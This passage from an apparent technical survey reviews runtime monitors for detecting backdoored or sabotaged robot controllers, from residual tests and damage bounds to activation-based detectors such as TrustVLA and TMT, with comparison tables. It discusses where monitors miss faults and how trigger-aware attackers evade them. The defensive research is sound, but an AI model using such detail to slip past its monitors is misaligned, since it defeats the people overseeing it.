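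More recent work has mostly refined the same tests. *AVMON* (Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, 2024) combines learned control invariants with residual prediction, again to find false sensor values. Several newer papers deal with changes in a healthy robot's behaviour over time. *Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-based Anomaly Detection for under-constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (2025) reports tests, most of them lasting 12 hours, in which a fan disturbed a robot hanging from cables. Fixed models correctly recognised normal operation only about 50% of the time because the robot's behaviour drifted, while a model that kept updating reached 99.4%.

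A monitor that adapts to every change will also adapt to a slow fault. *A Collaborative Reasoning Framework for Anomaly Diagnostics in Underwater Robotics* (2025) compares an underwater vehicle with a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside it. Ocean currents slowly shift the residuals, so the monitor updates its estimates of their mean and spread, but only while an operator confirms that the vehicle is working normally. If the twin runs the same compromised network as the vehicle, both misbehave in the same way and the residual disappears.

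A single threshold also works poorly for a robot that does several kinds of task. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies CUSUM to the errors of a program that predicts how traffic will move. Separate thresholds for different driving modes gave shorter detection delays than one global threshold, at the same or a lower false alarm rate. A docking robot could have one threshold for crossing the floor and a tighter one for the last 30 cm.

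The response can also depend on the size of the residual. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has two thresholds for each sensor, one for degraded operation and a higher one for critical faults. Satellite positioning and a laser scanner back each other up, so a fault in one alone doesn't trigger an emergency response. This is sensible for sensor faults, but none of these recent results measures how well the tests catch an altered controller.

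### How much damage can go unnoticed

Every residual test lets small deviations pass. In the docking example, a robot that stops 4 cm from the dock has a residual of 4% of 4 cm, or 0.16 cm. That is below the allowance, so the score stays at zero and the monitor never raises an alarm. The monitor also misses a robot that stops anywhere else within 5 cm of the dock, and it misses fault C if the wrong goal is within that distance. The 40-second rule from the previous section catches both faults if the robot ends up more than 1 cm from the dock, so it helps to use both checks.

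The test does limit how bad an undetected fault can be. Each step raises the score by at least $|r| - b$, and without an alarm the score never exceeds the threshold $\tau$. Over $n$ steps, the residuals therefore add up to at most

$$n b + \tau.$$

No residual can exceed $b + \tau = 1.2$ cm, so the error in the robot's speed is at most 6 cm per second, compared with 18 cm per second under fault B.

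How far the robot can stray from its proper path depends on what happens to earlier deviations. By the definition of the closed-loop residual, the docking robot's distance follows

$$d_{k+1} = 0.96\, d_k + r_k.$$

Each step removes 4% of any existing deviation, so a constant residual of 0.2 cm makes the deviation level off at $0.2 / 0.04 = 5$ cm. The threshold allows 1 cm more, so without an alarm the robot is never more than 6 cm from where a healthy one would be. This limit holds for any network and any length of time, as long as the measurements are correct and nobody has tampered with the monitor. An engineer can check whether the dock and the people around it can tolerate 6 cm and an extra 6 cm per second, and lower the threshold if they can't.

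In other systems, small deviations can add up, as when slightly too much water flows into a tank at every step. Urbina and colleagues therefore measure the largest undetected deviation per unit of time. They assume an opponent who knows the monitor and always stays below its threshold. The detection rate is then zero by definition, so they compare the undetected damage, rather than the usual detection rate, with the average time between false alarms.

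In their water treatment testbed, a tank would overflow if the true level rose 0.3 metres above the sensor's reading. A test that judged each residual separately prevented this only with many false alarms, while a CUSUM test prevented it with about one every 170 minutes. That rate is a rough estimate because it is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation.

A better model also slows an undetected attack. In another part of the testbed, a pH below 5 would damage membranes and pipes. An attack could reach that level undetected in less than 3 minutes when the detector used a linear model. With the most detailed nonlinear model, it took more than 5 minutes, which gave the operators more time but did not remove the danger.

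Urbina and colleagues obtained these results for false sensor readings. The same reasoning applies to a compromised controller only if the monitor uses the controller residual or the closed-loop residual. The plant residual sets no limit, because it stays at zero for any command that the motors carry out.

### What a reference controller costs

Both useful residuals need a trusted reference controller, but if a good one exists, it should arguably drive the robot instead of the network. This objection is correct for the docking robot, because the hand-written controller that Younesi and colleagues' network imitates tracks a path slightly better than the network does. An owner with access to that controller would have no reason to run the network.

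The network is worth keeping when the reference is too slow or too crude to drive the robot. Some networks imitate an optimising controller that takes seconds to compute each command. That controller could check one command in 50, which for the docking robot means one every 10 seconds. It would find fault A within 10 seconds of the robot stopping. However, fault B does most of its harm in three steps, and a check would fall within those steps only about 6% of the time. Occasional checks therefore suit faults that persist.

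A crude reference can check every command. Choi and colleagues assumed a PID controller, a common textbook design that reacts to the current error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, instead of reproducing their vehicles' control programs. Fitting the equations took less than a minute per vehicle, and on one quadrotor the accuracy stopped improving after about five flights. However, a simple PID controller may overshoot in a turn where the real controller doesn't, so the monitor needs a higher threshold to tolerate the difference.

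The difficulty grows with the quality of the network. A residual measures how much the two controllers disagree, but it can't show which one is right. If the network swerves around a box that the reference doesn't know about, the residual is as large as it would be for sabotage. The network therefore sets off the most false alarms in the situations the owner bought it to handle. Using a second network as the reference doesn't easily solve this, because it may contain the same backdoor if it learned from the same poisoned data.

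One remedy is to define a set of permitted commands instead of a single correct one. *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (Franchetti, Low and colleagues) describes such a monitor for robots that must avoid obstacles. At each step, the controller may brake, remain stopped if it has already stopped, or choose a new speed and curve if the nearest obstacle is far enough away. The network chooses within these limits, so the engineer doesn't need to know the best route. In demonstrations on a ground robot and a car, the monitor prevented a malicious operator from driving into obstacles. However, it can't detect a robot that stands still forever (fault A) or drives safely to the wrong place (fault C), because all of that robot's commands are permitted.

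The other remedy is to use a reference only where the job is simple. A delivery robot may need a network to get through a crowded corridor, but the last 30 cm before the dock need only one simple manoeuvre, which an engineer can specify in an afternoon. A reference for this stretch would catch faults A and B, and if it can finish the docking, it can also take over when the alarm sounds. In the corridor, nobody can specify the correct command for every camera image, so a monitor has to learn normal behaviour from recorded runs.

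## Learning what normal behaviour looks like

A learned anomaly detector is built from recordings instead of a written model. An engineer collects runs in which the robot worked properly, fits a statistical model to them, and uses it to score each new step by how much it differs from the recordings. She then sets a threshold that few normal runs exceed. Nobody has to describe the fault or specify the correct command, so the approach suits jobs such as driving through a crowded corridor.

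A very simple detector would be enough for the docking robot. Suppose the engineer records 100 healthy dockings and finds that, 10 cm from the dock, the speed averages 2 cm per second with a standard deviation of 0.1. She has in effect recovered the reference controller from data. If the detector's score is the number of standard deviations from the average speed, a stopped robot (fault A) scores 20 and a robot moving at 20 cm per second (fault B) scores 180.

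This works because she can compare each new step with recorded steps at the same distance. Camera images almost never repeat exactly, so a detector that uses them needs another way to find comparable recordings.

### Scoring the choice of action

BehaviorGuard, the defence by Yu and colleagues for networks trained by reinforcement learning, avoids this problem by ignoring the situation and looking only at the network's choice of action. In a video game, the network gives each of $K$ possible joystick moves a probability at every step. From clean runs, the defender computes the mean $\mu_k$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each move $k$. The program then expresses the current probability $p_k$ of each move as a number of standard deviations from its mean:

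$$z_k = \frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k + \epsilon},$$

where the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The drift score $D_t$ at step $t$ is half the sum of the squares:

$$D_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_K^2\right).$$

To judge a whole run of $T$ steps, BehaviorGuard combines the average drift score with a tail statistic, the share of steps whose drift score is rare:

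$$\text{tail} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat f(D_t) < \tau_{\text{tail}}\right].$$

Here $\hat f$ is a smoothed histogram of drift scores, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The cut-off $\tau_{\text{tail}}$ is the 5th percentile of the histogram's height at the clean scores, so about 5% of clean steps count as rare. BehaviorGuard expresses both statistics in standard deviations from their clean averages, adds them and divides by $\sqrt{2}$. It flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs.

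During a run, BehaviorGuard can also correct the network's actions. A step counts as drifting if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from clean steps. After five drifting steps in a row, BehaviorGuard starts replacing the network's action with the most common action at the same step number in clean runs. It does this with a probability of one half at each step until the drift stops.

On four Atari games, the AUROC was above 0.90. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the healthy network averaged 445.3 points and the compromised one 33.1 when its trigger was present. With BehaviorGuard running, the compromised network scored 517.8 with a threshold at the 97th percentile and 508.9 with one at the 95th. BehaviorGuard increased the time needed to play 1,000 games from 13.75 to 16.22 minutes, or about 18%, after a one-off calibration of 18.81 minutes.

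Yu and colleagues also tested BehaviorGuard on three contests between simulated humanoids or four-legged robots. The drift scores of compromised networks were unusually uniform in these contests but unusually spread out on Atari, so a defender can't assume that sabotage always increases variation. For these contests, BehaviorGuard adds a third statistic, which measures how abruptly the rarity of the scores changes from one step to the next. Adding it raised the share of triggered runs caught at a false alarm rate of 1% from 45–52% to 88–92%, although the AUROC was already 0.80 to 0.84 without it.

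Ignoring the situation is a serious weakness when monitoring a robot. Suppose the docking robot chose only between "fast" (above 10 cm per second) and "slow", always with certainty. On a run from 200 cm away, a healthy robot drives fast for about a quarter of the steps. The mean probability of "fast" is then 0.25 and its standard deviation 0.43, which gives every fast step a drift score of 3 and every slow step a score of one third. Because a quarter of healthy steps score 3, the 95th-percentile threshold is 3. Fault B adds two fast steps right beside the dock. These also score 3, so they don't exceed the threshold, and two extra steps hardly change the statistics for the whole run.

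Fault A is easier to detect. If "stop" is a separate action that a healthy robot almost never chooses on the way, its standard deviation is tiny, so its drift score would be very large. The correction would start after five steps, or one second.

But the correction could do harm, because it depends on the step number and not on the robot's position. Suppose the reference comes from runs that began 200 cm from the dock. At step 17 of such a run, the robot is 100 cm away and correctly drives at 20 cm per second. If a later run begins 20 cm from the dock, the robot is 10 cm away at step 17, and the "corrected" command of 20 cm per second is fault B. Atari games begin in much the same way each time, so the step number is a better indication of the game's current state.

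Yu and colleagues note that the baseline may need recalibrating when conditions change, for example after a network update. They did not test the detector against attackers who deliberately minimise drift, leaving that to future work. The AUROC above 0.90 was therefore measured only against attackers who took no account of this detector.

### Scoring the action together with the situation

In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) score each action together with the state in which the network produced it. A fast command beside the dock then counts as unusual even if fast commands are common elsewhere. The detector needs only the states and actions, so it works even when the supplier reveals neither the network's weights nor its action probabilities.

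It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity from examples and gives each prediction a variance, a measure of its uncertainty. The variance is low near the examples and rises with distance from them. With a single noise-free example at distance $s$, it is

$$1 - e^{-s^2/\ell^2},$$

where the length scale $\ell$ determines how far an example's influence reaches. At half a length scale the variance is 0.22, and at two length scales it is 0.98. PolicyGuard trains its Gaussian process to predict the final reward of a game, but for detection it uses only the variance. A high variance means that the current behaviour is far from anything in the recordings.

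Distance in raw pixels would mean little, so a recurrent neural network (one that processes a sequence step by step) first condenses the states and actions so far into a short list of numbers. The Gaussian process measures distances between these lists. It also compares whole episodes, which is a problem in the middle of a run because the episode isn't finished.

Guo and Huang solve this with pseudo-trajectories. The program builds each one by taking the actual steps so far and appending the remaining steps of a recorded normal episode. It does this with many recorded episodes, computes the variance at the current step for each pseudo-trajectory, and averages the middle half of the results so that a few odd continuations don't distort the score. Accuracy fell when the program used fewer than 64 pseudo-trajectories.

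Guo and Huang fitted the model on 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps. PolicyGuard's average AUROC was 0.856 on three Atari games and 0.859 on four simulated two-player contests. STRIP, a rival method, did better on the Atari games, with 0.900, but it needs the action probabilities. On a backdoor built differently, STRIP fell to 0.482, no better than guessing, while PolicyGuard reached 0.868. A method that uses only behaviour has an advantage because it doesn't depend on how the supplier hid the fault.

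The test is also demanding, because it uses only the first four steps after the trigger. The compromised networks took at least seven bad steps to lose an Atari game and ten to lose a contest, so an alarm within four steps would leave time to intervene. Fault B leaves less time, because it does most of its harm in three steps.

Guo and Huang also tested PolicyGuard against a newer attack. It caught 75.3% of the triggered steps in Pong, with a false alarm rate of 10.1%, and 79.6% in Breakout, with a rate of 9.7%. These rates are per step, so a robot receiving five commands a second would have a false alarm about every two seconds. If steps were independent, waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce that to about one every four minutes, but the detector would then catch only 43% to 50% of faults within their first three steps. The real figures will differ because neighbouring steps resemble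 each other. Still, PolicyGuard would need a much stricter threshold before anyone could connect it to a robot's brakes.

Random noise in the states also reduces the detector's accuracy. The detector tolerated noise up to a magnitude of 0.2 on Guo and Huang's scale, but its performance dropped sharply beyond that. Performance fell less in Pong and Breakout, where the input is an image, than in the contests, where it is a list of positions and speeds. This is a concern for a docking robot, whose input is also a short list of numbers.

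Unlike Yu and colleagues, Guo and Huang tested attackers who knew about the detector. In two of the contests, the altered network either failed to misbehave when triggered, or played noticeably worse without the trigger and had results that varied widely with it. In Breakout, the detector's AUROC was still 0.837. In both experiments, the defender updated the Gaussian process after the attack.

### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

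*PolicyGuard* also contains a theorem that a triggered step has a higher expected score than a normal one. The appendix lists three assumptions: the recordings come from a clean environment, a set of representative points describes the normal behaviour in them, and a triggered step lies farther from its nearest representative point than a normal step does, by more than some fixed margin.

That third assumption, that triggered steps are farther from normal behaviour, is almost the same as the conclusion that they score higher, because the variance is designed to rise with that distance. A buyer needs to know whether triggered steps really are farther away, and the theorem doesn't address this. A robot that stops 1 cm short of the dock may well be closer to normal behaviour than a healthy robot with a slipping wheel.

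The proof also wrongly assumes that being farther from the nearest representative point means being farther from all of them. Even a repaired proof would compare only average scores, and a detector can score bad steps higher on average and still miss most of them. The evidence for PolicyGuard is therefore its measured accuracy.

### Detectors built for robot arms

Other research develops detectors for robots that learned a task by imitation and sometimes fail at it. These failures are accidents, such as a part slipping out of the gripper. The detectors also work from normal runs, though, and some of the tests use real robots.

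*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents a failure detector called FAIL-Detect. It first learns a score from successful demonstrations. The paper's best score, logpZO, comes from a network trained to turn the observations in those demonstrations into random noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. The network turns familiar observations into typical noise, but tends to turn unfamiliar ones into unusually large numbers. The score is the sum of the squares of the numbers it produces. FAIL-Detect then sets a threshold for each moment of the task, because a score that is normal while the gripper closes may be abnormal while it waits.

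Xu and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks, including placing a square nut on a peg and passing a hammer from one arm to another, and on a real station where two Franka arms folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failed runs flagged and the share of successful runs not flagged. Guessing would score 50%. The best scores averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. These figures slightly overstate what an operator could expect, because they take the best of several candidate scores in each setting, while an operator has to choose one in advance. Computing logpZO took 0.033 to 0.04 seconds per step on two of the simulated tasks, fast enough for a robot that receives a command every 0.2 seconds.

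*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only when two signs of trouble coincide, one of which is several unfamiliar observations in a row. To measure unfamiliarity, FIPER trains a network on successful runs to copy the output of another network, which has fixed random weights. The copy is less accurate on unfamiliar observations, so FIPER uses the difference between the two outputs as the score.

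The other sign is uncertainty about what to do. The robot controllers in these tests generate each short plan at random from a learned distribution, so FIPER can sample many plans and compare them. It measures their entropy, which is low when the plans fall into a few tight groups and high when they scatter. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, they differ a lot, but their entropy is low because they form two tight groups. FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps, so a single odd image doesn't set off the alarm.

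Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair to a target. It needed only 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. The results depended heavily on the type of threshold:

| Threshold | Failed runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm (share of the longest run) | Guaranteed limit on false alarms |
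|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limit for each moment | 91% | 35% | 0.30 | No |
| Band around the average run | 72% | 16% | 0.47 | Yes |
| One constant limit | 59% | 13% | 0.45 | Yes |

The headline balanced accuracy of 78% comes from the first row, where more than a third of good runs trigger the alarm. At that rate, a robot that docks 20 times a day would stop unnecessarily about seven times.

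Newer detectors extend the approach to vision-language-action models. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.909 on 600 simulated runs, without using any labelled failures. The AUROC was only 0.788 for individual moments within a run, so the detector is better at identifying which runs will fail than when they are going wrong. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also needs no failure data. It checks for both unfamiliar internal features and disagreement between successive plans, but can miss failures in which the features and plans look consistent, such as when a robot confidently stops or ignores its instructions.

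Those two examples closely resemble faults A and C. An accidental failure often begins with the controller being uncertain what to do, but a compromised controller may have learned its bad behaviour as thoroughly as its good behaviour. In that case FIPER, which needs both signs, would raise no alarm, however strange the observations were. An owner worried about sabotage could set it to raise an alarm on either sign alone. With a constant limit, this setting flagged 93% of the accidental failures but also 57% of successful runs.

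### What a calibrated threshold guarantees

Most of these robot detectors set their threshold by applying the conformal prediction rule described earlier to the highest score in each successful run. This limits the chance, for example to 5%, that a new successful run under the same conditions sets off the alarm. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) calibrates on 19 successful runs per task, the fewest that allow a 5% limit, so its threshold is the highest score in any of them.

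The guarantee covers only false alarms. A detector that ignored the robot and flagged 5% of runs at random would satisfy it, with false alarms on 5% of good runs, but would catch only 5% of sabotaged ones. Römer and colleagues point out that a guarantee about missed failures would require failure data. For a backdoor, that means recordings of the robot with the trigger active, and an owner who had those would already have found the backdoor.

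*SAFECAST* (2026) trains its detector on runs labelled as successes or failures, but it calibrates the threshold on successful runs, so the threshold still limits only false alarms. The labels may well improve detection of the kinds of failure in the training set, but a hidden behaviour is unlikely to be among them.

In practice, false alarms often exceed even the guaranteed limit. Römer and colleagues averaged their results over tolerated false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, with a mean of 5.5%, but the two thresholds with a guarantee flagged 13% and 16% of successful runs. Some of the excess probably comes from test runs with deliberately changed conditions, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers also used the same recordings for training and calibration, although the guarantee strictly holds only if these are separate. And 10 recordings are too few to guarantee a low rate, since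 on average one new run in 11 will score higher than all 10.

A detector calibrated on normal runs can become useless when conditions change. Xu and colleagues calibrated FAIL-Detect on normal runs, then gave a real robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one, or a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it. Most of the candidate scores performed worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs under the new conditions helped, but an operator would have to collect those runs after every change. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), FIPER's score for unfamiliar observations flagged about 60% of successful runs on real robots, although the threshold was meant to flag only about 10%.

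*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware and drifting sensors break the guarantee over time. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a simpler threshold without the small-sample correction and describes its error rate as approximate. The stated rate is therefore a starting point, and an operator should count the false alarms on her own robot.

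### When the recordings come from the suspect

A buyer who wants recordings of normal behaviour can usually get them only from the controller she doesn't trust. These recordings are still useful, because those without the trigger show normal behaviour. They also match how that particular controller behaves, which keeps false alarms down.

If the trigger fires during recording, the recorded data will include sabotaged episodes. At a rate of one run in 1,000, 20,000 recorded episodes would contain about 20 of them. These hardly affect a percentile threshold, but they can give the model examples close to the bad behaviour, so the variance there may be low when the trigger fires again. Guo and Huang assume a clean environment for recording, which they admit may not always be feasible. For the docking robot, such an environment would rule out every successful run, because the trigger zone surrounds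 the dock and the robot has to enter it.

Recording only successful runs excludes some of the sabotaged ones. A robot with fault A never reaches the dock, so its runs don't qualify. Runs with fault B can still qualify if success means only that the robot docked. The engineer should check the recordings against written rules, such as the speed limit near the dock, before she trains anything on them.

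The published results may also be better than a buyer could achieve with her own recordings. Guo and Huang describe fitting the model to normal runs of the suspect network, but their experiments used recordings from networks other than the ones they tested. Yu and colleagues report that a backdoor slightly shifts a network's choices even when the trigger is absent. That shift would be a useful warning sign, but it shows up only in comparison with a healthy network. If the baseline comes from the suspect network, it already includes the shift, so the score won't reflect it.

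### From games to robots

Neither BehaviorGuard's developers nor PolicyGuard's have published a test of their method on a physical robot, and Guo and Huang list this among their method's limitations. Several features of the games make detection easier. An Atari network picks from a short list of moves and gives each a probability, whereas the docking controller outputs two wheel speeds and no probabilities. BehaviorGuard's drift score needs those probabilities, and Yu and colleagues leave extending their correction to continuous commands for future work.

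Data is also easy to collect in a game. A computer can play 20,000 episodes without supervision, but a robot that docks 20 times a day would need almost three years to complete that many runs. Simulated dockings would be faster, although the detector might then flag every difference between the simulator and the real floor. FAIL-Detect and FIPER show that a few dozen real runs or fewer can be enough to calibrate a threshold, at least in a fixed workspace.

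Those robot tests have the opposite gap, because they covered accidental failures and not backdoors. The same detector can perform quite differently on the two, since a sabotaged robot may not act like a confused one. The next section includes a comparison of eleven detectors on robot models that contain backdoors.

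## Reading the activity inside the network

A sabotaged robot can pursue a wrong goal through ordinary movements. For the docking robot, a monitor can catch this fault (fault C) by checking the robot's position against the operator's order. But when someone tells a robot arm to put the soup in the basket, the order contains no coordinates to check the arm's position against. If the arm picks up a knife instead, it reaches, grips and lifts much as it would for the soup, so a detector trained on normal motion may not flag it.

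A monitor can get more information by reading the network's internal activity before the arm moves. A neural network computes its command in layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. The command depends only on the activations in the last layer, so a network that outputs commands for the wrong errand must have different activations there from one that follows the order. A new but legitimate task also changes the activations, so the monitor must distinguish this change from one caused by sabotage.

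To read the activations, the owner has to run the network on her own computer, with software that exposes its inner layers. If the supplier runs the network remotely, she can use these methods only by trusting the supplier to report the activations honestly.

### Counting unusual neurons

The approach began with image classifiers. *Rule-Based Runtime Mitigation Against Poison Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) presents AntidoteRT, a tool that records which neuron patterns accompany right and wrong answers. AntidoteRT then uses these patterns to detect images that contain a trigger and to correct the classifier's answer.

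Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, applied a similar idea to a network trained by reinforcement learning to cross a grid without stepping into lava. The compromised network and a healthy one both succeeded in about 95% of episodes without the trigger, but the compromised one walked into the lava when the trigger was in view.

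Vyas and colleagues recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 trigger-free episodes and noted the range that contained the middle 96%. Their detector counts the activations outside this range and flags the episode if there are too many. It caught 92% of the triggered episodes, with a false alarm rate of 3%, and needed very little computation. The trigger looked like a normal part of the scene, and an older defence that filters unfamiliar elements out of the image had failed against a similar trigger in the game Breakout.

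The 92% is somewhat optimistic, because Vyas and colleagues tried nine ranges with 80 thresholds each and reported the best result.

### Measuring uncertainty at every token

Vision-language-action models are far larger than that network. They divide the camera image into patches and turn each patch into a token, which is a list of numbers. They also turn the words of the instruction into tokens, and every layer updates all the tokens. OpenVLA, which researchers often use for such tests, divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 patches.

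Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, measure the model's uncertainty at every token and every layer. The last stage of a language model gives each of the $V$ entries in its vocabulary a score. TrustVLA applies this stage to the activations after every layer, takes the exponential of each score and adds up the results. The sum is the token's total evidence $E$, and its uncertainty is

$$\text{EU} = \frac{V}{E + 2V}.$$

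With no evidence the uncertainty is one half, and it approaches zero as the evidence grows.

Fu and colleagues studied two attacks, BadVLA and INFUSE, both of which make the robot fail at its task. In a normal run, the uncertainty varies across the image. When the trigger was present, the uncertainty became almost uniform in the later layers. This can happen if the trigger multiplies the evidence for every token. For example, two tokens with evidence $2V$ and $8V$ have uncertainties of 0.25 and 0.10. Multiplying the evidence by ten lowers the uncertainties to 0.045 and 0.012, which shrinks the gap from 0.15 to 0.03. In the first layer, the trigger instead made the uncertainty vary more than usual.

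TrustVLA combines five statistics: the average uncertainty, the lowest uncertainty, the highest evidence in any layer, the average evidence in the late layers, and the spread of uncertainty across the image in the first layer. It rescales each one using clean runs, so that a higher number is more suspicious, and adds them up to a score $R$. The threshold is

$$\tau = Q(R) + \lambda \cdot \text{MAD}(R),$$

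where $Q$ is a high percentile of the clean scores, MAD (the median absolute deviation) is the typical distance of a clean score from the median, and $\lambda$ is a constant chosen in advance.

Fu and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm. TrustVLA flagged 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs under BadVLA and all 2,000 under INFUSE, and it raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs of each compromised model. For each query (a request to the model for its next actions), the check took 6 to 21 milliseconds on average, compared with 103 to 114 milliseconds for the model itself. In a smaller test, the false alarm rate fell from 17% with five clean samples for calibration to 2.5% with 40.

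After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for a small region of the image, at most 16 of the 256 patches, that brings the score back to normal when hidden. It paints over that region and gives the model the repaired image. If no region works, it reports a failure so that the robot can stop. In simulation, TrustVLA raised the success rate under the trigger from zero to between 84% and 98%. On a real arm, the trigger had cut success to one run in 30 on each of two tasks. With TrustVLA, the arm succeeded in 15 of 30 runs on one task and 24 of 30 on the other.

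Some of the same researchers had presented a related defence, Bera, a few months earlier in *When Attention Betrays* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026). Bera measures how far each image token lies from the average clean token, relative to how much clean tokens vary. It treats a token as suspicious only if this distance is large and the later layers give the token unusually high weight. It then reconstructs the image without the suspicious patches.

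Fu and colleagues also tested TrustVLA on two networks that an attacker had adapted to evade it. It caught all 100 triggered runs and raised no false alarms in 100 clean ones, but they don't claim that it would withstand every attacker who knows about it. Their proof that it detects triggers has the same weakness as PolicyGuard's theorem, because it assumes that triggered runs score higher than clean ones.

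### Predicting the next layer

*TMT* (October 2026) presents a detector that learns only from normal runs and isn't designed around particular attacks. The detector computes a token score and a transition score at every query and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold.

The token score measures how unfamiliar the tokens are when they enter the main part of the model. TMT trains a small network $f$ on tokens $X$ from normal runs, mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions $t$:

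$$Z = (1-t)X + t\epsilon.$$

From this mixture, $f$ learns to output $\epsilon - X$. During monitoring, $f$ receives the tokens without any noise ($t = 0$). Because the noise is zero on average, the ideal output is then $-X$, and the token score is the average squared error:

$$s_M = \frac{\lVert X + f(X, 0; c) \rVert^2}{Nd}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the number of values in each, and $c$ is the average token from the previous query, which gives $f$ context. Suppose a value in $X$ is 2.0. If $f$ outputs $-1.9$ for a familiar scene, the squared error is 0.01. If $f$ outputs $-0.5$ for an unfamiliar scene, the squared error is 2.25.

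The transition score is a residual for the network's activations instead of the robot's position. Let $H_\ell$ be the tokens at layer $\ell$. The change from one layer to the next, divided by its typical size $\sigma_\ell$, is

$$\Delta_\ell = \frac{H_{\ell+1} - H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}.$$

A second small network $g$ learns to predict this change from $H_\ell$ in normal runs. The score is the average squared error over the $K$ tokens that $g$ predicts worst:

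$$s_D = \frac{1}{Kd}\sum_{i \in \text{worst } K} \lVert g(H_\ell)_i - \Delta_{\ell,i} \rVert^2.$$

Averaging over all tokens could hide a disturbance that affects only a few of them. A large error means that the activations entering the layer are unlike those $g$ learned from. It doesn't mean that the layer has malfunctioned, because a layer always computes the same function.

For the token score, the threshold is the 99th percentile of the highest scores in separate normal runs, plus their median absolute deviation. For the transition score, TMT computes the share of normal runs whose highest score is at least as large as the current one. TMT raises an alarm if that share falls below a set cutoff.

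TMT applies the transition score to only one pair of neighbouring layers, which it chooses after detecting a first incident. It detects an incident when the token score flags a run on a familiar task and the prediction errors across the layers confirm it. TMT then selects the pair with the most abnormal error and uses it from then on. Nobody has to label the run as sabotage, but the trigger must have fired once before TMT can choose the pair.

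### Eleven detectors on unfamiliar tasks

TMT's developers compared it with ten other detectors. They fitted all eleven on normal runs from three tasks in LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, and tested them on the other seven, using three compromised versions of an OpenVLA model. Under BadVLA, the arm moves away from the objects it should handle. Under GoBA, it picks up and carries the wrong object, which is the robot arm's equivalent of fault C. Under DropVLA, the gripper opens when it should stay closed.

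STRIP, TeCo, DeDe and DUP-MS are backdoor detectors for image or language models. Deep SVDD, RND, ReDiffuser, logpZO and FIPER learn what normal runs look like and flag departures from them. RND uses the copying method described earlier for FIPER, here applied to the robot's state. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate, then the false alarm rate:

| Detector | BadVLA (task abandoned) | GoBA (wrong goal) | DropVLA (gripper opens) |
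|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 100% / 0.57% | 83.43% / 8.57% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | 100% / 0.57% | 18% / 50.86% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| ReDiffuser | 100% / 4% | 15.14% / 0.29% | 22.8% / 0% |
| STRIP | 22.57% / 0% | 4% / 0% | 0.8% / 2% |
| TeCo | 0.57% / 7.71% | 5.71% / 0.86% | 6% / 1.6% |
| DeDe | 0.57% / 3.43% | 2% / 6.86% | 0% / 0% |
| DUP-MS | 0% / 0.29% | 4.86% / 0% | 1.6% / 2% |
| Deep SVDD | 0% / 43.71% | 42.86% / 42.86% | 20% / 16.8% |
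| RND | 1.43% / 8.57% | 0.57% / 37.43% | 16.8% / 30.4% |
| logpZO | 0% / 2.86% | 0.29% / 41.43% | 10% / 40% |
| FIPER | 0% / 1.71% | 5.14% / 1.14% | 26% / 0% |

TMT is the only detector that caught most of the runs with a wrong goal. It did so quickly, on average 0.28 queries after the trigger appeared. Its false alarm rate of 8.57% is still a burden, because a robot that does 20 jobs a day would have about 12 false alarms a week. Under DropVLA the alarm came after 5.68 queries on average. Each query produces a short sequence of actions, so an arm holding a knife would probably have dropped it before the alarm.

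Some of the other detectors failed mainly because of their thresholds. STRIP's AUROC under GoBA was 0.94, but it caught only 4% of triggered runs. A lower threshold would have caught more, but an owner without triggered runs can't know how much lower to set it. FIPER's AUROC under BadVLA was 0.000, so practically every triggered run scored lower than every normal one. FIPER raises an alarm only for high scores; an alarm for unusually low scores might have caught them all.

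### Familiar tasks and a real arm

An owner whose robot repeats the same few jobs can record all of them in advance, and several simpler detectors then do much better. *TMT* also reports tests in which every detector had normal runs from all the tasks, and a test on a real arm. The real arm had four pick-and-place tasks, two for fitting and two for testing. In one demonstration, someone told the arm to put a carrot in a pot, and it picked up a knife instead. The table gives the results for GoBA, again as detection rate and false alarm rate:

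| Detector | Simulation, new tasks | Simulation, familiar tasks | Real arm, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | 83.43% / 8.57% | 95.4% / 0.6% | 100% / 0% |
| RND | 0.57% / 37.43% | 85.8% / 3.4% | 100% / 0% |
| logpZO | 0.29% / 41.43% | 99.6% / 11.6% | 66.67% / 0% |
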